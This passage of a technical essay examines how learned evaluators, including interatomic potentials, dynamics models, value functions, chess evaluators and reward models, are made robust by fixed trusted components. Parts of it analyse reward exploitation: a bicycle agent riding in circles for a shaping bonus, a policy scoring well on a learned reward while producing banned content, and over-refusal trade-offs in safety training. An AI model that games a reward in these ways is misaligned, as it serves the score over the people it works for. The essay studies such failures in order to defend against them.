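Yan and colleagues' remedy was to add a standard formula for the repulsion between nuclei, the Ziegler–Biersack–Littmark (ZBL) potential:

U(d) = (Z₁Z₂e² / 4πε₀d) × φ(d/a)

The first factor is the electrical repulsion between two bare nuclei with atomic numbers Z₁ and Z₂ at distance d. The second, φ, is a fixed function that falls from 1 towards 0 as d grows, because electrons shield the nuclei from each other. The length a also comes from a fixed formula, so the potential has no parameters to train. Yan and colleagues smoothly reduced the repulsion to zero between 0.9 and 1.8 Å.

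Now suppose the learned term can lower the energy by at most 20 eV. For two lithium nuclei, the formula gives the following values.

| Distance | Fixed repulsion | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 Å | 7.7 eV | −12.3 eV |
| 0.5 Å | 38 eV | 18 eV |
| 0.15 Å | 408 eV | 388 eV |

The repulsion grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so it eventually outweighs any learned error of limited size. At 1,200 K the typical thermal energy is about 0.1 eV, far too little to reach a total of 18 eV, so ions can't collapse to 0.5 Å. But the first row shows that an error of 20 eV could still create a false minimum at 0.9 Å. The smaller the possible error, the greater the distance at which the repulsion outweighs it. Without a clip, a learned term may have no limit on its size, or one far larger than any value in its training data.

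The bound of 2(B + b) helps little here, because B could be huge. The repulsion formula might be wrong by 100 eV at 0.15 Å without affecting any simulation at 1,200 K, since both the true and the predicted energies would be far too high to reach. An evaluator has to be accurate only for candidates that the optimiser might choose, as long as it scores all the others badly enough that the optimiser rejects them.

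Yan and colleagues compared training with and without the fixed repulsion over three rounds, each using a 500-picosecond simulation. The table shows the share of simulated structures in which atoms had clustered unphysically.

| Temperature of the simulation | Learned potential alone | With fixed repulsion |
|---|---|---|
| 100–400 K | 0% | 0% |
| 500–800 K | 19.9% | 0% |
| 800–1,200 K | 57.9% | 0% |

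After these three rounds, the version with fixed repulsion had been trained on 207 structures and reproduced the change in crystal structure and the movement of the lithium ions. A version trained on only 25 structures did nearly as well. At 1,000 K, its measure of how quickly lithium spreads was 0.583, compared with 0.575 in the reference model.

The figure of 25 overstates the saving, because Yan and colleagues picked those structures from the 802 they had collected over 13 rounds, to cover as much variety as possible. The 207 structures are a better guide to what a new project would need. The experiment also used an earlier learned potential instead of quantum-mechanical calculations, both to supply the training energies and to check the results. That potential's output is probably smoother and easier to fit than the output of real quantum calculations, and it has its own breakdown distance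 of 1.15 Å. The experiment therefore shows that 25 structures are enough to reproduce another learned model, but reproducing quantum calculations might take more. This doesn't weaken the main result, because ions 0.13 Å apart are clearly wrong even without a precise reference.

### Replacing the learned energy or adding to it

Designers have combined learned energies with fixed repulsion in two ways, which give different guarantees. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning inter-atomic potential model for accurate irradiation damage simulations*, made the repulsion take over at short distances, using the weighted sum described earlier:

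energy = w × ZBL + (1 − w) × learned energy

In one model of aluminium, the weight w depends on the distance from an atom to its nearest neighbour. It is 1 below 1.2 Å, where the learned term has no influence, and 0 above 2.0 Å. The model predicted that knocking an aluminium atom out of place takes 26.5 eV on average, close to the recommended value of 25 eV.

The transition is the risky part of this design. Halfway through it, w falls by about 2.3 per Å. If the learned energy is 10 eV above the ZBL energy at that point, the change in w alone adds an attractive force of about 23 eV per Å between the atoms. Wang and colleagues tried several transition ranges before choosing this one.

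Liu, Byggmästar and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale machine-learning molecular dynamics simulation of primary radiation damage in tungsten*, introduced the combined model that Yan and colleagues later used. They added the repulsion to the learned energy:

energy = learned energy + ZBL

The repulsion fades out at long distances, but nothing switches off the learned term at short ones. Liu and colleagues call it crucial that the learned term be negligible at short distances. To make it so, they included isolated pairs of tungsten atoms and crystals with atoms squeezed close together in the training data. They then plotted the learned term separately for a pair of atoms and confirmed that it was tiny compared with the repulsion.

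Yan and colleagues say that the repulsion alone describes the interaction below 0.9 Å. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because their fading function multiplies only the repulsion and leaves the learned term present at 0.9 Å and below. The data that might have kept that term small contained almost no close lithium pairs. They did check that the total energy of two lithium atoms keeps rising as they approach, which is enough to prevent an isolated pair from collapsing. Anyone who uses this additive design for another material should repeat that check for every pair of elements, or clip the learned term.

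Both designs still need data at intermediate distances. Byggmästar and colleagues, whose potentials also include a fixed repulsion, warn that the transition to ordinary distances can behave badly unless training data guide it. They calculated extra structures in which one atom squeezes between two neighbours, covering all 405 combinations of their nine elements. One of their two potentials is based on a Gaussian process, which suits the additive design because its correction fades by itself far from the data.

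Fixed repulsion is now a standard option. *Nutmeg and SPICE* (Eastman, Pritchard and colleagues, 2024) adds it to its models of drug-like molecules and fades it out at about the length of a chemical bond. *RuNNer 2.0* (Knoll, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) offers it as an add-on for every type of potential the software can train.

### Why this case is favourable

Fixed repulsion works well for atoms partly because engineers know in advance where the dangerous errors are. They can tell whether a structure is in that region from one number, the distance between two nuclei. Atoms at ordinary temperatures never enter the region, so a huge penalty there excludes nothing useful.

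The penalty also doesn't have to be accurate to prevent collapse. Yan and colleagues say the parameters and even the form of the repulsion are "not particularly critical" for this purpose. *Deep-learning interatomic potential for irradiation damage simulations in MoS2* (2020) lists several formulas that could replace ZBL. Simulations of radiation damage need more accuracy because atoms collide at high energy, and Liu and colleagues used a version of ZBL fitted specifically to tungsten.

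Even for atoms, fixed repulsion deals with only some of the errors. Yuan and Head-Gordon also found holes in arrangements where atoms drift too far apart, and a short-range repulsion has no effect on those.

The quadrotor is a harder case because its residual is less reliable at high speed, and fast flight is often what the planner is meant to achieve. A large fixed penalty on speed would stop the planner from choosing overrated fast routes, but it would also rule out good fast routes.

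## Known dynamics and structured value functions

A planner that looks many steps ahead predicts each state from the previous prediction, so small errors in the dynamics model can grow into large errors in a plan's score. Engineers can reduce these errors by building known equations into the model. They can also build what they know about good and bad states into the value function.

### How small model errors become large value errors

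Suppose a model adds 1 cm of forward error to a robot's predicted position at every step. If the system shrinks existing errors by 10% per step, the total error never exceeds 10 cm. If it leaves them unchanged, the prediction is off by 50 cm after 50 steps. If it enlarges them by 10% per step, as an unstable system might, the prediction is off by 11.6 m after the same 50 steps.

A value estimate adds up the rewards along the predicted path, so errors that have already accumulated in the predicted positions accumulate again in the value. Suppose each step adds a position error of 0.01 m, earlier errors neither shrink nor grow, and the reward changes by 1 for each metre. After t steps the predicted reward is off by 0.01t, and with γ = 0.99 the discounted sum of these errors is 99. If the positions were right but the reward function were off by 0.01 on every step, the sum would be 1.

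Planning adds the optimiser's curse to this, because a planner keeps the action sequence with the best predicted total, which is often one the model overrates.

*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) gives an example of a robot pushing an object. A common simple model assumes that an object doesn't roll or slide away when pushed. If the object does roll, a planner with this model pushes too hard, over-corrects repeatedly and eventually drives the object off the surface.

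### PhIHP: known equations, a learned residual and a learned value

In *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Sigaud and Thome (2024) put known equations into the model and learned the entire value function. Their method, PhIHP, has three stages.

1. Fit a dynamics model to a few thousand steps of real experience. The model is the sum of a frictionless equation of motion, whose physical parameters training can adjust, and a small neural network. A penalty keeps the network's output small, as in APHYNITY.
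2. Simulate experience with this model, and use it to train a policy and a critic, Q. This stage uses no more real data.
3. At each real step, generate 200 random action sequences and 20 from the policy. Simulate each for three to six steps, then add the predicted rewards to a weighted Q for the last state. Keep the best ten, draw new sequences around them, and do this three times in all.

El Asri and colleagues compared PhIHP with two methods that use no physical knowledge. TD3 learns a policy and a critic from real experience, without a dynamics model. TD-MPC also learns a black-box dynamics model and plans with it. The tasks are to swing up or balance simulated pendulums and poles. The table gives the average return over ten runs, where higher is better, with the number of real steps, in thousands, in parentheses.

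| Task | PhIHP | TD-MPC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −263 (2) | −276 (26) | −229 (86) |
| Pendulum swing-up | −356 (5) | −395 (28) | −368 (57) |
| Cartpole | 500 (5) | 432 (23) | 464 (108) |
| Cartpole swing-up | 453 (5) | 460 (76) | 354 (27) |
| Acrobot | −138 (5) | −249 (10) | −237 (233) |
| Acrobot swing-up | 371 (15) | 373 (135) | 119 (500) |

PhIHP's clearest gain is that it needs less data, taking 2 to 15 times fewer steps than TD-MPC and 5 to 47 times fewer than TD3. Its returns were significantly better than TD-MPC's on two tasks, significantly worse on Cartpole swing-up, and not significantly different on the other three.

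The step counts measure how long each method took to reach 90% of its own best return, so TD3 looks quick on Cartpole swing-up partly because its best return there was poor. PhIHP's counts don't vary between runs and also appear in its list of settings, so they are probably fixed data budgets that El Asri and colleagues chose.

They also replaced the known equation with a network, creating a black-box model, to measure how much the physics contributed. Averaged over the six tasks, the physics-informed model did better, both when the planner worked alone and when it had a policy and critic. The difference was largest for a TD3 policy trained only on simulated experience, which roughly matched TD3 trained on real experience when it used the physics-informed model but did far worse with the black-box one.

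This is good evidence that the physics reduced exploitation, because the policy was trained inside the model, where it had every opportunity to exploit the model's errors, and then tested in the real task. El Asri and colleagues didn't compare predicted returns with actual ones, though, so the amount of overrating is unknown. On Pendulum swing-up, they found that the black-box model still predicted unfamiliar states badly after its planner's return had caught up, so a good return doesn't show that the model is accurate.

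Accurate dynamics were not enough without a value function. A planner that used the true dynamics without one never reached the target on Acrobot and scored −500, the minimum. It planned 30 steps ahead, and the target was beyond that horizon, so every plan seemed equally bad.

The tasks favour PhIHP in that the known equations lack only friction. The original simulations had none, and El Asri and colleagues added it to make the equations incomplete. For the pendulum, the residual had to learn a single term proportional to the angular velocity. A real robot may also have flexible joints, delays and contacts. El Asri and colleagues leave tasks with larger gaps between the equations and reality to future work.

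### When better physics raises returns

A more accurate model doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) trained policies inside two kinds of learned model, an ordinary network and one that fixed the form of the equations of motion for rigid bodies and learned only the masses and potential energy.

They explained the results with the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. Over ten units of time, a small difference between trajectories grows about 3,000-fold with an exponent of 0.8 and shrinks to about a fifth with an exponent of −0.16. The maximum return is 1,000.

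| Task | Exponent | One-step error, ordinary | One-step error, physical | Return, ordinary | Return, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | −0.16 | 0.0015 | 0.00006 | 899 | 900 |
| Pendulum | −0.08 | 0.0011 | 0.00003 | 787 | 787 |
| Reacher | −0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.00005 | 943 | 943 |
| Cart with 2 poles | 0.32 | 0.0050 | 0.0007 | 786 | 828 |
| Acrobot | 0.43 | 0.0080 | 0.0005 | 765 | 912 |
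| Acrobot with 3 links | 0.62 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 740 | 929 |
| Cart with 3 poles | 0.81 | 0.0120 | 0.0006 | 757 | 917 |

On the three tasks with negative exponents, the physical model was at least 25 times more accurate than the ordinary model, but it achieved practically the same returns and only halved the data needed. On the other four tasks, it achieved higher returns and needed a quarter of the data, and the ordinary model failed to solve three of them.

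Ramesh and Ravindran conclude that accuracy matters mainly where errors grow fast. That seems right, but the tasks with positive exponents also had fewer motors than joints, and the ordinary network's one-step errors were several times larger on those tasks. The comparison can't separate these causes. The simulations had no friction or contacts, so the fixed equations had exactly the right form.

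### Planning H steps with exact dynamics

If the dynamics and rewards are exact, the only possible error is in the learned value at the end of the plan. Let V*(s) be the best achievable return from state s, and suppose the learned value V̂ is within ε of V* in every state. The planner chooses the H-step plan with the highest total of

discounted rewards over H steps + γ^H V̂(final state)

It can overrate the chosen plan by at most γ^H ε and underrate the best plan by the same amount. As in the basic bound, the choice then loses at most 2γ^H ε. If the planner carries out all H steps before planning again, the next choice can lose the same amount, discounted by γ^H. The total loss is at most

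2γ^H ε × (1 + γ^H + γ^2H + …) = 2γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H)

Bhardwaj and colleagues derive this limit from a more general theorem. The limit falls quickly as the horizon H grows. However, most controllers carry out only the first action before planning again, so they can lose up to 2γ^H ε at every step, and the limit becomes 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ).

| Steps planned (γ = 0.99) | Limit if each plan runs to its end | Limit if the planner replans every step |
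|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198ε | 198ε |
| 10 | 19ε | 181ε |
| 50 | 3.1ε | 121ε |
| 200 | 0.3ε | 27ε |

Bhardwaj and colleagues state the smaller limit without requiring the robot to finish each plan before replanning, but a two-step example shows that this requirement is necessary. Suppose a robot can go straight for a reward of 0 or take a detour for a reward of −1.9, and the true value of every state is 0. The learned value is +1 after a detour followed by a straight step, and −1 otherwise, so ε = 1. The plan "detour, then straight" scores −1.9 + 0.98 = −0.92, and "straight, then straight" scores −0.98. The robot takes the detour, replans, and chooses another detour for the same reason, so it never takes the straight step. Its total loss is 190, which exceeds the smaller limit of 98.5.

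This is a worst case, and replanning usually helps because it corrects errors in the model. El Asri and colleagues found that replanning more often always improved PhIHP's performance. Neither limit applies directly to PhIHP, because its model is inexact and its planner multiplies the final Q by a weight between 0.03 and 1.5, chosen for each task.

### What changes when the model is biased

With an inexact model, a longer plan reduces the influence of the learned value but gives model errors more time to accumulate. Bhardwaj and colleagues' theorem includes both effects. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the learned value is off by at most 10. Suppose also that the model's rewards are off by at most 0.001 and that it misplaces at most 0.05% of the probability of the next state. If each plan runs to its end, the theorem gives these limits.

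| Steps planned | Loss from model error | Loss from the learned value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,980 | 1,990 |
| 50 | 13 | 31 | 43 |
| 150 | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.1 | 50 |

No policy can lose more than 100 here, so the limit for one step is uninformative. The best horizon is about 150 steps, but an engineer would need to know both errors in advance to find it this way. The theorem is also of little use for most mechanical systems. If a deterministic model predicts a position of 1.001 m and the true position is 1.000 m, the model gives the true position zero probability, even if the error is harmless. A useful limit would have to account for the distance between the predicted and true states.

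Bhardwaj and colleagues' method, MPQ(λ), avoids choosing one horizon. It blends the learned Q with the model's predictions at every step:

Q^λ(s, a) = (1 − λ)Q(s, a) + λ[r(s, a) + γQ^λ(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the model's predicted next state. With λ = 0 the planner uses only the learned Q, and with λ = 1 it relies on the model to the end of the horizon. With λ = 0.8, predictions ten or more steps ahead get about 11% of the weight. Training starts with λ near 1, when the learned Q is still poor, and lowers λ as Q improves.

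In one test, the model used half the true masses of a cart and pole, so the planner pushed too gently. MPQ(λ) overcame this bias for a wide range of λ, but it performed badly when λ was 0.95 or higher, and its performance began to decline when λ was below 0.6. In another simulated task, a robot hand had to turn a pen, and the model's values for the pen's mass, inertia and friction were too high. MPQ(λ) raised the success rate by more than 30% over planning with the same biased model. When the model's values were double the true ones, MPQ(λ) could no longer match a planner with the true model.

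With a very biased model, training on the cart and pole sometimes diverged or failed to improve. This is probably in part because MPQ(λ) also uses the blended estimate as the training target for Q, so errors in the trusted model enter the learned value. An engineer who doubts the model can train Q on observed rewards and transitions alone, but this requires more data.

### A known baseline in the value function

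Engineers may also know roughly how good each state is, for example from its distance to a goal. They can then write the value function as a fixed baseline plus a learned correction:

V(s) = Φ(s) + r(s)

This is equivalent to an older technique called potential-based reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. A learner that receives these shaped rewards learns exactly the correction r.

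In a task with two states, for example, a robot moves from A to B for no reward, then from B to the end for a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 9 for A and 10 for B. Suppose the baseline assigns 6 to A, 8 to B and 0 to the end.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward for the next move | 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2 | 10 + 0 − 8 = 2 |
| Value learned from shaped rewards | 1.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3 | 2 |
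| Baseline plus learned value | 9 | 10 |

The best policy stays the same because the added rewards cancel along any path. Each +γΦ(s′) cancels the discounted −Φ(s′) from the next step, which leaves only −Φ at the starting state, whatever the robot does. Other bonuses don't have this property. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

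The cancellation is incomplete if a planner stops after H steps, because γ^H Φ(final state) remains. The baseline then acts as the value at the end of the plan and can change the planner's choice.

Wiewiora showed in 2003 that when a learner stores its values in a table, shaping has the same effect as initializing those values with Φ. A baseline therefore reduces the data the learner needs, but its influence disappears with enough experience. In states without data, a table keeps the baseline's value but a neural network may not, so shaping alone does not protect against extrapolation error.

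Clipping the correction r provides that protection. If Φ is always within B of V* and r is clipped at b, then ε in the H-step bound is at most B + b. With B = b = 1, γ = 0.99 and 50-step plans carried out in full, a planner with exact dynamics loses at most about 6 in total. A one-step planner with the same value function could lose almost 400.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan used a baseline h differently in their 2021 work on heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. They add (1 − λ)γh(s′) to the reward and reduce the discount factor from γ to λγ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, this shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 9, and h estimates the return after that. Learning becomes easier, but the best policy changes if h is wrong, so they raise λ to 1 during training. Their analysis favours a baseline that is too low over one that is too high, because the policy learns to visit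 states where h is inflated.

### Limits on what a value can be

Even without a baseline, an engineer often knows the range of possible returns. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every state's value is between 0 and 100. Clipping the value function to this range stops its estimates from growing without bound when a network trains on its own overestimates. Clipping does little to improve the ranking of actions, because an unfamiliar action with a true value of 5 can still score 100.

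Physics can supply tighter limits for each state. Suppose a robot loses one point per step, as in the folding and packing tasks, and takes ten steps per second. If it is 20 m from its goal and can't exceed 2 m per second, it needs at least 100 steps, so its undiscounted value is at most −100. If a tested controller always finishes from this state within 150 steps, the best achievable value is at least −150. Clipping the network's estimate to this range limits its error to at most 50.

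### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

Methods that learn from a fixed batch of data can also limit errors without domain knowledge, by penalising actions unlike those in the batch. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) lowers Q for actions the current policy is likely to take and raises it for actions in the data. Other methods subtract an estimate of the model's uncertainty from the reward.

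The penalty has a useful guarantee if it is at least as large as the error. Let f be the evaluator, v the true value and u(x) a penalty that always covers the error at x. If c has the highest f − u, and a is truly the best candidate, then

v(c) ≥ f(c) − u(c) ≥ f(a) − u(a) ≥ v(a) − 2u(a)

The loss therefore depends only on the uncertainty about the best candidate, however large the errors are elsewhere, whereas the basic bound depends on the largest error anywhere. It is hard to find a u that covers the error, because a network can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

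A penalty also doesn't distinguish good unfamiliar actions from bad ones. Suppose a familiar action is worth 6, and two unfamiliar actions are worth 9 and 3. A learned evaluator scores the three actions 6, 7 and 8, in that order, so the optimiser picks the worst. A penalty of 5 on unfamiliar actions makes it pick the familiar one, which is safe but worth 3 less than the best action. A trusted score with an error of at most 1 would rank the best action first. If that score were off by 5 on the unfamiliar actions, it could be as misleading as the learned evaluator.

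The two methods combine well. A trusted part and a clipped residual limit the error to B + b, so the penalty never needs to be larger than that. The evaluator is therefore less conservative about unfamiliar actions than one that relies on the penalty alone.

### Chess engines, where the hand-written part lost

Computer chess is the best-documented case of developers removing a trusted part because a learned one had surpassed it. The chess program Stockfish searches through sequences of legal moves and uses an evaluator to score the positions it reaches. For years, this evaluator was a formula that developers wrote by hand using concepts from chess experts and tuned with test games.

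Stockfish's developers added a neural network on 6 August 2020. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network was about 90 Elo points stronger than the formula over 100,000 games. Elo is a scale of playing strength, and a lead of 90 points corresponds to an expected score of about 63%.

They combined the two evaluators on the same day. A change by the developer MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, used the network only for positions where the two sides had roughly equal material, and used the formula for the rest because it was quicker to compute. In two tests the hybrid won 847 games, lost 583 and drew the rest. Stockfish 12 was the first release to use the network by default.

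The hybrid had a weakness in fortresses, which are positions where one side has more material but can't break through. Because of the difference in material, the hybrid evaluated these positions with the formula, which overrated the stronger side. A later change, Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses*, made the hybrid use the network more often as the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move increased.

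The developers deleted the formula in July 2023. According to the note on that change, Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the formula made up about a quarter of the program's code, and removing it weakened the program by about 2 Elo in each of three tests of 100,000 games. The July date comes from *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619*, in which Buchwald (2023) cleaned up the leftover code on 13 July. A copy of the project's wiki, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, gives August instead and lists the formula as about 250 Elo weaker than the network by then. The first release without the formula, Stockfish 16.1, used a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to judge.

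That smaller network later failed on a fortress too. *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (anematode, 2026) removed it in May 2026 and described a game in which the material difference had sent every position to the weaker network. The hybrid's trouble therefore came partly from the fixed rule that chose between evaluators, and a learned evaluator chosen by the same rule had the same trouble.

Sutton predicted this kind of outcome in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a year before the network arrived. He argues that building human knowledge into AI helps at first, then plateaus and can even hold back progress, while methods that use more computation, above all search and learning, eventually do better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He also warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry, so his argument covers more than expert rules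 of thumb, although he notes that modern vision systems keep convolution and some invariances.

One reply is that Stockfish's developers removed only the approximate knowledge. The search still uses exact rules to generate legal moves and detect checkmate, stalemate and repetition. In PhIHP's terms, they replaced the value function and kept the dynamics. Some chess knowledge has also returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added information on which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added pairs of pawns. Training sets the weight of these inputs, so they don't restrict the score.

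The reply has a limit, because DeepMind's MuZero later matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, at chess, shogi and Go, although only AlphaZero had the rules inside its search. But MuZero trained on millions of games, and the program that ran those games applied the rules exactly. The bitter lesson therefore seems strongest where accurate experience is very easy to generate. Stockfish 19's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, while PhIHP had a few thousand steps.

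The known equations of a robot are less reliable than the rules of chess, because they leave out friction, wear and contact, but more reliable than Stockfish's old formula, which encoded expert advice about good positions. As data accumulate, a wholly learned model may become more accurate than the equations, and the engineer has to check whether it has. Stockfish's developers could measure a difference of 2 Elo because they could easily play 100,000 games. A robotics team with a few hundred trials couldn't detect a difference that small, and a rare failure on a real robot can do far more harm than a lost game.

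## Reward models with a fixed component

A designer who trains a robot or a language model from human preferences usually knows some of what should earn a high score. For example, a robot that has to press a button should move towards it, and an answer to a mathematics problem should match the reference answer. The designer can add a fixed score based on this knowledge to the learned one, or use the knowledge as a gate, which limits the range of scores the learned part can give. Adding is simpler, but a large enough learned score can outweigh the fixed one.

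### Adding a learned correction to a prior reward

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used addition to train robots. They keep a prior reward r⁰ unchanged and train a residual r′:

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

The residual network receives the prior's value as an input, alongside the state s and the action a. Every few thousand steps, a teacher compares pairs of recordings, each 50 steps long, and picks the better one in each pair. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the recordings' total rewards and minimises

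−log P(the teacher's choices) + ‖r′‖²

where the last term keeps the residual small. In practice, Cao and colleagues replace that term with a tanh function at the end of the network, which smoothly clips the residual to between −1 and 1.

They tried three kinds of prior. The hand-written one subtracts two distances, from the robot's hand to the object and from the object to its goal. For the language prior, GPT-5 wrote a reward function from a description of the task. For the imitation prior, they trained a network to learn a reward from 50 demonstrations, then froze it.

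Simulated robots learned faster with each of the three priors than with PEBBLE, the preference-learning method that the design extends. The gains were clearest when the teacher made mistakes. On a button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues flipped some of the teacher's choices at random and measured how often the trained robot succeeded. The baseline for this test was MRN, another preference-learning method.

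| Reward | 10% wrong labels | 15% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| With the hand-written prior | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| With the language prior | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| With the imitation prior | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The prior helps because wrong labels can't change it, so the robot still gets some reward for approaching the button. But when 15% of the labels were wrong, the robot still failed about half the time, even with the best prior.

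Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. After 600,000 simulated steps, the arm pushed a block to its goal in 70% of trials when trained with a prior and 50% when trained on preferences alone. When it had to pick the block up and carry it, the rates were 85% and 0%. By 800,000 steps, the pushing rates were 95% and 90%, but the arm trained on preferences alone still never picked up and carried the block. These preferences came from the simulator's true reward. In a separate simulated task, five volunteers supplied 400 preferences, and the prior sped up learning too.

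Freezing the prior also mattered. Success reached 100% when Cao and colleagues froze the imitation reward and combined it with a residual, but stalled at about 20% when they instead retrained that reward on preferences.

### Why the residual could undo a reversed prior

In another test, Cao and colleagues reversed the hand-written prior so that it rewarded the robot for staying away from the button. A robot trained on this prior alone learned nothing useful, but one trained with the residual added still reached 100% success.

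For example, suppose the distance d to the button runs from 0 to 1 metre. The correct reward falls with distance, but the reversed prior is +d. If the learned residual is 1 − 2d, which stays between −1 and 1, the prior and residual sum to 1 − d, which ranks every position correctly.

The residual can reverse a correct prior in the same way. If the prior is −d and the residual learned from misleading preferences is 2d − 1, the sum is d − 1, and the robot earns more reward by staying away. The design therefore doesn't protect a good prior, because whether the residual corrects the prior or corrupts it depends only on the preferences. Although the residual can correct a bad prior, starting with one can slow learning. On a door-unlocking task, the system with a reversed prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no prior.

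A residual between −1 and 1 can change the difference between two states by almost 2. The hand-written priors range from about 0.01 to 1 in size, and the language priors lie between −1 and 1, so the residual can reverse almost any comparison based on these priors. Cao and colleagues intended this, and they scale down any prior that varies too much for the residual to correct.

An engineer who wants protection needs the opposite proportions, with the prior outweighing the residual. If the prior gives −10 for a step in which the robot touches a person, the residual can offset at most 2 of that, so contact always scores at least 8 less than an otherwise equal step without it. But this guarantee covers only single steps. A robot can still come out ahead by touching someone once if that gains it an extra 0.5 on each of the next 20 steps. To prevent this, the penalty has to exceed everything the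 robot could gain afterwards, or the contact has to end the episode.

The experiments measured learning speed and success, not exploitation. High success on the true task shows that exploitation wasn't bad enough to ruin these policies. But the teacher kept supplying new preferences about the robot's current behaviour, so the residual was corrected as that behaviour changed. A reward model that stops learning before optimisation begins doesn't get these corrections.

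A later design, *CoRe* (2026), also adds an image-based residual to a reward function written by a language model. It generates several candidate functions and keeps those that agree best with the preference labels. This should give a better starting point, but it makes the fixed part depend on the same labels as the residual, so a mistake common to many labels can affect both.

### Adding rules to a language model's reward

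For language models, the fixed part is often a set of written rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, described an early version at OpenAI. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a score for handling unsafe requests properly:

total reward = learned reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is usually a language model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement about the answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", is true. People write the statements and decide which combinations are good, and training fits only the weights w.

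The weights have to make the total rank answers correctly. For each pair in which the rules prefer one answer, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total for the worse answer − total for the better answer)

Suppose the learned reward is 5 for an answer with banned instructions and 2 for a good refusal. The loss reaches zero only when the rules add at least 4 more points to the refusal than to the banned answer. If they add exactly 4 to the refusal and nothing to the banned answer, the refusal scores 6 and the banned answer scores 5. But if the language model later produces a banned answer with a learned reward of 7, that answer scores higher than the refusal. The learned reward has no limit here, so the ranking holds only for scores like those in the fitting data.

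Members of the research team graded the trained models' answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| Reward used in training | Answers without banned content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety preferences | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The model trained with rules had a higher F1 than the one trained with human safety data because it refused fewer safe requests, though it also produced more banned content. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, passed 95.2% of the first model's answers to unsafe requests from real chats and 98.8% of the second's.

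Mu and colleagues also ran automated tests, but they acknowledge that these used the same graded statements as the training reward, so the errors may be correlated. The human grading is better evidence, although it shows only that behaviour improved on ordinary prompts, not that the reward can withstand a search for high scores. The rules are also only as reliable as the model that applies them. The largest grader was right about 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

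Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, added checks to a learned reward, with a language model selecting which checks to run for each request. One check compares the factual claims of two answers. Another writes and runs short programs to test requirements such as a word limit. The final score is the unweighted sum of the learned reward and the check results.

Accuracy averaged 72.5% on tests of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone. Most of the gain came from the checking procedures. When Peng and colleagues replaced the fact-checking procedure with a language model that scored answers directly, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 73.1% to 54.0%.

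Even with equal weights, a fluent answer can win despite ignoring an explicit requirement, and it can do so more easily when the user has set several. The score for explicit requirements is the average over all of them, so breaking the only requirement lowers the score by a full point, but breaking one of four lowers it by only 0.25.

Peng and colleagues also trained a language model on pairs of answers that each system had ranked. The model scored 54.8% on a set of factual questions before this training, 51.6% after training with the learned reward alone, and 55.3% after training with the checks as well. The reward model seems to have favoured something other than accuracy, and the checks seem to have prevented some of the harm. This was only one round of training, though, and Peng and colleagues didn't report how the learned reward changed.

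*AgentV-RL* (2026) trains a language model to do the checking itself. When this model picked the best of 32 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy was 73.8%, and with 128 answers it rose to 79.0%. For an ordinary reasoning model of the same size, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 72.4%.

### Using the verifier as a gate

For mathematics problems with a known answer, a program called a verifier can check whether a proposed answer is equivalent to the known one. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared several verifiers with a learned reward model on 750 answers to problems where automatic checking is hard. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that are accepted.

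| Check | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule | 97.5% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best rule | 100% | 68.4% | 0% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 89.3% | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 67.7% | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 78.5% | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The best rule accepted no wrong answers but missed almost a third of the right ones, often because of their format. The reward model accepted most of the right answers but also nearly half of the wrong ones. When its threshold was raised to 7, it still accepted 18% of the wrong answers and found fewer right answers than the rule.

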